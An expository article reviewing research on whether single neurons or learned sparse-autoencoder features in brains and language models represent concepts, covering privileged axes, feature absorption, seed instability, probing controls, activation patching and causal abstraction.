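Experiments on this question began with networks that recognise images. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images that scored highest along random directions in the space of the units' activity. The images in each set seemed to share an obvious theme, so the team concluded that the meaning lay in the whole space and not in individual units. But people easily find themes in a handful of pictures, and the team did not measure how well the themes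 fitted.

David Bau and colleagues used such a score in 2017. In images where people had marked objects, parts, textures and colours, they measured how well the regions where a unit was active matched each marked concept. As they gradually rotated a layer's axes, the number of distinct concepts that single axes matched fell. This was strong evidence that the layer's units were special, at least for the marked concepts.

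Later work compared systems with each other, which avoids the need for a list. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams asked whether single units in one network have counterparts in another. They found that the match got worse when they rotated one network's axes, and this held across networks with different designs and training data. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues took up the same question for brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025). *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's later results as showing that the original axes match across systems better than random ones, both in networks for vision and hearing and in sensory cortex.

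De Varda and colleagues ran this test on 12 fairly small language models. They studied the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. No rectifier acts on these numbers individually, and Elhage and colleagues had used the residual stream as an example of a layer without special axes. For each unit in one model, de Varda and colleagues found the best-correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after a random rotation and after the rotation that gave the best match.

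The average correlation between models was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is tiny but unlikely to be chance, since it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Random directions therefore capture most of what a unit shares with its counterpart in another model. The original units also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of words, better than random axes did. The best rotation matched them much better than either. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks worked about as well as a separate one for each, so these models have axes that fit the researchers' labels much better than their units do.

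The comparison with people's brains gave a similar ranking but much lower correlations. In scans of the brain's language areas, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Even the higher correlations account for at most about half a percent of the variance, and each point in a scan covers many neurons, so this is only weak evidence about single neurons.

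Explanations for privileged axes also differ. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes them entirely to functions that act on one unit at a time. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks have so few economical solutions that two networks that solve the same task will also share the same privileged axes. The small preference for such axes in the residual stream is hard for both accounts to explain, because no function acts on individual units there. De Varda and colleagues found that this preference was near zero before training and grew during it. They suggest that it may come from rectified units elsewhere in the model or from the training method, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

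### What a single coordinate can represent

In both brains and networks, the units' axes are usually not arbitrary, but many units are still best described as coordinates in a joint code. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes an example from earlier research by Chang and Tsao, who found that neurons in face-selective cortex encode a face by its position along about 50 axes, and that a single neuron's firing rate gives the position along one of them. Two very different faces with the same position on that axis produce the same rate, so the population can represent each face but the single neuron can't.

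Saying that such a unit represents X can mean several things. The weakest claim is that its activity carries some information about X, as unit 1's does for cats, cars and trees in the picture example. A stronger claim is that the unit is a better guide to X than a random direction. De Varda and colleagues tested this for language models, and a polysemantic unit can meet this standard. A third possible meaning is that the population represents X and the unit contributes with a certain weight. In this sense, unit 1 helps to represent cars even though its activity falls when there is a car, because the car reader gives it a weight of −0.5.

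The plain claim that unit 1 represents cats suggests more than any of these, namely that someone could tell from unit 1 alone whether the picture contains a cat. This is possible if the picture contains only one thing. But unit 1's activity is 0 both when the picture is empty and when it contains a cat, a car and a tree, and it is 0.5 both for a cat with a car and for a cat with a tree. Only unit 2, whose activity does not depend on cats, distinguishes those last two pictures.

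## Learned features as a replacement for single units

In the picture example, the cat, car and tree readers each have a single meaning, at least when each picture contains only one thing, but neither unit does. Someone who knew the three directions could label the readers' outputs instead of the units. In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance, or even how many there are. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find candidate directions in the activity of the first. They call these directions learned features, and many have hoped that each feature would have one meaning even where the units have several.

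### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the network they want to study on a large amount of text and record the activity x of the n units at one place in it. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce each recorded x in three steps:

1. The encoder computes m numbers, one for each feature, where m is usually much larger than n. Each number is a weighted sum of the units' activity plus a constant.
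2. A nonlinear function σ turns most of these numbers into zeros. It can be a rectifier, which removes the negative ones, or a top-k rule, which keeps only the k largest. The remaining numbers are the features' activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get x̂, an approximation of x.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write these steps as two equations, in which the columns of W_dec are the features' directions:

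f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight. A top-k rule needs no penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.

In the picture example, an autoencoder could use the cat, car and tree directions for both its encoder and its decoder. A picture of a car gives x = (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder and a rectifier turn this into the activations (0, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. A picture of a cat and a car gives x = (0.5, 0.87) and the activations (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder then returns (0.25, 0.43), which points in the same direction as x but is half as long.

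Training favours directions that rebuild the activity with few active features. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. In 2023, teams led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham separately reported that many of these features were easy to interpret and seemed to have one meaning each. Bricken's team suggested that a large enough dictionary (the full set of an autoencoder's features) might contain the model's "true features".

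### What happens as the dictionary grows

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. Bricken's team had already found a reason to doubt that learned features meet this standard. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but in a larger dictionary it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The split might not be a problem, since a larger dictionary may just describe the same thing in more detail.

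Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other features mostly duplicated information that the smaller dictionary already had, and some resembled several of its features at once, as if training had combined them.

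The picture example shows why training would do this. Suppose the autoencoder can learn a fourth feature but can use only one active feature per picture. If it learns the direction (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the picture of a cat with a car exactly. The fourth feature lowers the loss and has a clear label, "cat with car", although the network itself stores only cats, cars and trees.

Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. The second autoencoder described each feature with about four of its 2,304 elements. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When a language model was given descriptions of the elements and asked to pick the matching feature out of five, it was right 73 percent of the time,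 compared with 20 percent for guessing.

This is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but it does not show that the elements are. The elements come from the same kind of training as the features, and they account for only 55 percent of the variance in the features' directions. The experiments also covered only two fairly small language models.

### A general feature that stops responding

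Dictionaries can also contain features whose obvious label is wrong in some cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track a word's first letter, because the correct answer is always known. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found an example of what they call absorption. One feature was active for most words starting with S, but not for "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

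Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active features. The word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with an accurate "starts with S" feature needs two active features for that word. If the "short" feature also contains the "starts with S" direction, the dictionary can reconstruct the activation just as well with that feature alone.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four known features, one present 25 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Then they made one of the rare features occur only with the common one. The autoencoder's version of the common feature stopped responding whenever that rare feature was present, which lowered the average number of active features from 0.40 to 0.35.

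They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. The tests covered only spelling, and they probably missed some absorption because they counted only cases in which the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly took its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a partial form in which the general feature still responds weakly.

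A researcher who checks only the texts that activate a feature most strongly will not notice absorption, because they all fit the label. The errors are in texts where the feature should be active but isn't. Chanin and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect bias or deceptive behaviour.

### Different features from the same data

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If the features were a fact about the network, autoencoders with different seeds should learn mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing directions both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine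 of at least 0.7 for each (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, had 42 percent of their features in common. With nine such autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only 30 percent in common.

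Many of the features that only one of the two autoencoders learned were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words. The fact that a feature is easy to interpret therefore does not show that another training run would find it.

The size of the problem depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a penalty on the sum of the activations than with a top-k rule. Overlap was also greater with smaller dictionaries and longer training. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared.

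A feature can have a clear label even when the network has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers, the usual type of language model, whose weights were still random. Automatic labelling, in which a language model describes what each feature responds to, still produced plausible labels. This resembles the finding of number units in untrained image networks. Even with random weights, different words produce different activity, so some directions will single out a word or a group of similar words. To show that a feature reflects what a network has learned, researchers need to compare it with features from an untrained copy.

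### Better training, and the pragmatic defence

Gerasimov and colleagues give a more favourable account of the differences between seeds. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features either reappeared in nearly every run or belonged to a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

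The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing many of them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activity. As in the rotation argument, if many sets of axes describe a region about equally well, the seed can determine which set an autoencoder finds.

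Gerasimov and colleagues then built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. The new autoencoders reconstructed the activity nearly as well as ordinary ones. The team also lists other groups' methods for making features more reproducible, such as tying directions to typical examples in the data, combining several autoencoders, and training on text the model itself wrote.

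Results for image networks are more mixed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), 8, 33 and 58 percent of 640 sampled features carried over to all four other seeds in three settings. Even a reproducible feature may have the wrong label. Absorption lets the autoencoder use one fewer active feature whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" could appear in every run.

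Another reply is to stop looking for a single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Finding texts about chemistry may require only one broad feature, while studying how a model distinguishes the elements requires many narrow ones.

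This defence of the method is reasonable and compatible with all the results so far, but it limits what a feature can show about the network. If several dictionaries describe the same activity about equally well, finding a feature for Einstein in one of them doesn't show that the network has a separate component for Einstein. Researchers would need evidence about what the network does with the feature's direction.

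### The return to neurons

Part of the appeal of learned features was the belief that single neurons are too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the wrong activations. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units with a nonlinear function applied to each one. The earlier work used the block's output, where a weighted sum has mixed the units together. The paper instead uses the activity of each unit before this sum. There, the axes that correspond to single units have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

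They tested this on a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when all other units were held at their average activity. These sets were about 100 times smaller for neurons than for the MLP's output. A better method of estimating each unit's influence made the sets of neurons about as small as those of autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the preference.

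In a second example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". The groups made sense, but the descriptions of single neurons, written by a language model, did not always match them. A neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". So the study shows that a small number of neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of them has one meaning.

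In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million texts, recorded which neurons most influenced the next word, and linked neurons that were influential together unusually often. An algorithm then divided the network of links into communities, which the team tested on new texts.

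One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. The median was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons. It was only 0.053 when they kept those six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential in more than 20 percent of all texts, and removed the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers.

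Removing any one of the six neurons, even the strongest, made almost no difference because the others compensated. The strongest could nevertheless produce most of the effect alone. The label "promotes words starting with a vowel after 'an'" therefore fits the community much better than it fits any member, and an experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them was involved.

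Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 percent of the new texts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The share may be low partly because the method missed communities, particularly those that work across several words. Most of the communities whose function the team classified, again using descriptions from a language model, completed common phrases or suppressed particular words. This is encouraging for simple and frequent behaviours, but provides little evidence about whether small groups of neurons handle something like trust.

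### A proposed definition of the basic unit

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to settle what the basic units are by defining them before looking for them. They propose that a network's activity is a sum of a few "fundamental representational units", or atoms, drawn from a large set. An atom is a direction, so both neurons and learned features are candidates. They use two criteria to measure how well a set of candidates fits the definition.

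Fidelity is the share of the variance in the network's activity that the candidates can rebuild. Stability measures whether the candidates and their combinations can be told apart. If at most K atoms are active at once and the largest overlap between two atoms is μ, each pattern of activity has only one possible description when

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition fully, so the stability score measures how closely they meet it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite its name, a high score does not mean that autoencoders trained with different seeds would find the same atoms.

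The picture example shows what the condition rules out. The cosine between any two of the cat, car and tree directions is −0.5, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below the limit of 1 for one active atom but above the limit of 1/3 for two. (Hu and colleagues use an adjusted measure of overlap, but the ordinary cosine is enough here.) The same activity can then have two descriptions. A cat with a car gives (0.5, 0.87), and so does the tree direction with an activation of −1. If negative activations are allowed, "minus one tree" is the sparser description, although the picture shows a cat and a car.

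Hu and colleagues compared neurons with features from published autoencoders in three language models. Neurons had low stability but, as expected, high fidelity, since fidelity measures how well the candidates rebuild the neurons' own activity. The learned features were more stable but lost information. The team then trained five types of autoencoder on language and image models, including a new one that keeps a feature's activation only if it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. The new type had the highest average fidelity and stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Its fidelity ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 and its stability was always above 0.98, while the stability of top-k autoencoders on the language models was between about 0.4 and 0.55.

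The mathematical proof accompanying these results assumes that the activity is a sparse sum of nearly separate atoms. Under that assumption, it shows that an autoencoder with the right weights would rebuild the activity exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a stable atom may not have a single meaning, so they also had people judge how consistent the atoms' meanings were. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder type, more stable atoms tended to have more consistent meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But when they compared atoms with basic concepts from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings down into simple components, only about 1 percent of the concepts matched a single atom almost completely, and most needed more than six atoms. Even atoms that are stable and have consistent meanings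 therefore rarely correspond to the concepts people use as labels.

### A feature still needs a label

Learned features can separate variables that a network mixes in its units, but they don't remove the problem of covariation. A feature's activation is one number calculated from the activity of many units, and it can covary with as many things as a single unit's activity can. Leask and colleagues' autoencoder had a rugby feature that broke down into elements for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. These occur together in ordinary text, so separate features for them would often be active in the same places.

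The invented unit u shows why better reconstruction can't solve this. Suppose researchers record from many neurons that carry u's signal in mixed form, and an autoencoder recovers it perfectly. If the experiment used only rewards, the recovered feature would fit value, size and salience equally well, just as u did. The autoencoder receives only the neurons' activity and has no information about any of the three. To find out that the feature tracks salience, the researchers would still have to think of playing the loud tone.

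## Use: what the rest of the system does with a unit

The brain doesn't label its units, so one way to decide whether u represents value, size or salience is to find out what later parts of the brain do with its activity. A successful probe shows only that a variable can be decoded from a unit's activity. The system uses that information if a later part of the system receives the activity and the system does its task better because the activity carries the information.

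### How a probe can succeed where the system reads nothing

Suppose a layer has two units with activity a and b, and the next layer gives a weight of 2 to a and 0 to b. A probe on this layer recovers b perfectly, but the network's output would be the same if b were always zero. Real networks can have a lot of activity that later layers don't use. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. A probe can therefore read from at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden units' activity that have no effect on anything later.

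A probe can also learn the task itself, since a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activity that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied ELMo, an early language model. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from its activity with about 97 percent accuracy. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

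| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its score on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, the difference between those two accuracies, also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may come only from how easily a probe can identify words there.

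*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74 percent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the method's assumption that the activity itself can't contain what a probe needs for the random task.

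Researchers have proposed several alternatives. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activity. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising the labels raises it. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline, such as an earlier layer.

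Researchers still use control tasks, often to rule out one particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states would let the model recover an answer when transplanted. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by using only a state's position. The team therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

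Such controls make a claim about information much more secure. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activity genuinely encodes the property. But the unread unit b would pass all these tests. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken a good score as a sign of the information's quality, readability or extractability. Information can have all three even if the rest of the system never uses it.

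### How much of the activity a feature takes up

The share of variance in activity that a variable explains is a poor guide to how much the system uses that variable. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to compute several independent features of their inputs, some simple and some complex. The networks computed all of them almost perfectly, but features that were simple or learned earlier explained much more of the variance in the hidden units' activity.

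A layer can use two features equally even when one accounts for nearly all of the variance in its input. Suppose a and b are independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a layer's two units have activities 10a and b. Feature a then accounts for 99 percent of the layer's variance. If the next layer gives the units weights of 0.1 and 1, it uses both features equally. A researcher looking for the main sources of variance would find a and could easily miss b. A sparse autoencoder could miss b too, because leaving it out of the reconstruction would lose only 1 percent of the variance.

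The same caution applies to brains. Musall and colleagues found that adding task variables to movements only slightly improved predictions of neural activity in mice, but that doesn't show that the mice's brains made little use of the task variables.

### Three ways to intervene

To find out what a system uses, researchers have to change a unit's activity and observe the effect. Ablation means removing the unit's contribution:

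1. Run the system on an input and record its output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but hold the unit's activity at a fixed value, usually zero or its average.
3. Compare the two outputs, over many inputs.

The result of an ablation can depend on the value at which the unit is fixed. If a unit is never at zero in normal operation, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the information it carries. Ablation can also miss a unit's role if other units compensate, as in the six-neuron community that Shilov and colleagues found.

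In activation setting, the researcher chooses the unit's activity value according to a hypothesis. If high activity in a unit stands for a large reward, raising that activity on small-reward trials should make the animal behave as it does for large rewards. Electrical stimulation is a rough version of this, because it affects many neurons at once and may produce activity patterns that never occur naturally.

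An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes the value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activity with the stored activity.
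3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. The inserted activity is at least realistic for that component, since the model itself produced it. Researchers can also swap activity along a single direction v of length 1. If x_A and x_B are the component's activity in the two runs, and p_A and p_B are their positions along v, the new activity in run B is

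x_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

and everything at right angles to v stays the same.

### Information, use and possible error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probes and interventions in three criteria. A component's activity represents a property of the input, relative to a task, if:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
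- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on. Use is harder to test because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The researcher considers every successful probe that those layers could plausibly resemble, such as all the linear ones, and looks for an intervention that makes all these probes' predictions of the property less certain. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the system's output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information.

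The last condition excludes many effects on the output. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the intervention instead makes "was" the most likely continuation, the output may be worse, but this isn't evidence that the model was using the subject's number.

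To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with an error the model has made. Harding imagines that BERT, another language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because some layer represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes that layer's activity so that the probes predict "noun" while their predictions about other properties stay the same. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the layer had misrepresented the word.

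Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general, so they explain less. It also rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Naming a task does make a claim less general, but an experiment on one task can't support the broader claim that a unit represents value, with no task specified.

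Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a similar standard without the requirement of error. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He concludes that the evidence that single units represent concepts is very weak, because units that supposedly represent a concept often respond only weakly to its instances and don't play its role in the predictions.

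### Removing a unit removes everything it carries

Researchers often argue more simply that intervening on a unit changes behaviour related to X, so the unit represents X. This inference needs several assumptions:

- The intervention changed what the unit carries about X and nothing else that matters.
- The change affected behaviour by a route that the system normally uses.
- The intervention affected behaviour related to X more than other behaviour.
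- X describes the unit's role better than the other variables that covary with its activity.

The invented apple unit, whose spike count depends on both ripeness and size, shows how the assumption about changing only X can fail. Ablating the unit removes information about both, so if an animal then chooses worse apples, either loss could be responsible. Holding the count at 1.5, halfway between the unripe and ripe averages, would keep a later stage from favoring either ripe or unripe, but it would also remove the information about size. With many units, a researcher may be able to move the activity in a direction that affects only ripeness, but this is hardly possible with a single number.

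Methods that work on many units have a similar problem. One method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the information the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still succeed, and that the deletions may also remove information about other properties.

Interchange interventions avoid this if the two inputs differ only in X. Such pairs are easy to construct for simple sentences but much harder to find for most real inputs. The researcher must also assume that the inserted activity represents X correctly in the run it came from, which may itself be in doubt.

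### Effects through dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show how an intervention can produce exactly the expected change in behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose activity along one direction in a layer, p, is 1 when X is true and −1 when X is false, but the next layer doesn't use it. Activity along another direction, q, would change the network's answer if it were present, but it is 0 whether or not X is true. Swapping activity along p between a run where X is true and a run where X is false has no effect because the next layer doesn't use p. Swapping along q has no effect because its value is 0 in both runs.

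Now consider the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. The activity (p, q) is (1, 0) in a run where X is true and (−1, 0) in a run where X is false. Swapping along v from the first run into the second gives

(−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The intervention activates the direction q, which was inactive in both runs, and the answer changes as if X had become true. The intervention thus created the pathway that it seemed to show was already there.

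Makelov and colleagues found that swapping activity along a direction can be misleading in a language model that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so the method isn't always misleading.

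The same problem can arise with single units. Let unit 1 be (p + q)/√2 and unit 2 be (p − q)/√2. Both carry X equally well, but the next layer recovers q from the difference between them, which cancels their information about X. Swapping the activity of unit 1 alone disrupts this cancellation and changes the answer. An experimenter would therefore find that unit 1 covaries with X and that swapping its activity changes X-related behaviour, even though the two units together convey nothing about X to the next layer.

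In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, published a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion used by Makelov and colleagues can also cover good explanations, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how that team had trained and evaluated its interventions. They are right about the definition. Suppose two units both carry X, but the next layer reads only one. The direction halfway between them has a part that the next layer doesn't read, but swapping along it still changes the answer through the unit that the network normally reads.

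Researchers can therefore swap the whole layer as well, as a check. In the dormant case this changes nothing, because q is 0 in both runs, but in the harmless case it has the same effect as swapping along the direction. They can also check whether the altered activity ever occurs naturally. The activity (0, 1) does not.

### Damage that isn't specific

An effect on X-related behaviour is informative only when compared with effects on other behaviour. Cutting the optic nerve stops a monkey from choosing the picture that signals more juice, but it also stops the monkey from doing any other visual task, so nobody concludes that the nerve represents value.

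Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison for circuits, the small sets of a network's parts that researchers think produce a behaviour. They used six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and five language models with up to about 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated influence. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of the examples. They did this for whole components, meaning MLPs and attention heads (which move information between words), and separately for single MLP neurons.

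| Result with the first of two ranking methods | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when they removed the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Li and Subramani suggest that such components may do general work that every task needs.

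The neuron circuits were much more specific, which is encouraging for labeling single units. However, most of the neurons in the circuit for one example were missing from the circuits for most others, so a label such as "addition neuron" would fit few of them. When the team tested learned features in one model, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The other ranking method gave the same broad pattern but selected different parts. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. Whether a part counts as belonging to the circuit for addition can therefore depend more on the ranking method than on the task.

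### Matching a network to a simple causal model

A single ablation gives only one comparison, so many different accounts of the unit can explain the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set a more demanding test in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the system might solve its task, then checks whether the system behaves as the model predicts under a set of interventions.

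Their example is a task used with young children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within both pairs is the same. Two matching pairs call for "yes", as do two mismatched pairs. The causal model has three steps:

- B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is the same for the second pair.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

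A network fits this model if there is a map τ from its activity to the model's variables, and a matching map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the model, such that

τ(network run under intervention i) = model run under intervention ω(i)

A model is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the model's terms gives the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention on the model. Such a model leaves out detail but still predicts what interventions do.

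Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that fits. In simplified form, the objects in the second pair have the values x₃ and x₄, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes x₃ − x₄, another computes x₄ − x₃, and both set negative results to zero. Both units are at 0 if the objects match, and one of them is at 1 if they don't. The variable B₂ therefore corresponds to the two units together.

Neither unit represents sameness alone, though an experiment on just one could suggest that it does. Suppose the first pair matches and the second pair is (1, 0), so the two units are at 1 and 0 and the answer is "no". In another run, the second pair is (0, 1) and the units are at 0 and 1. The objects in the second pair differ in both runs, so B₂ is 0 in both. As the model predicts, replacing both units' activity in the first run with their activity from the second leaves the answer unchanged. But replacing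 only the first unit's activity puts both units at 0 and changes the answer to "yes", even though B₂ is the same in both runs.

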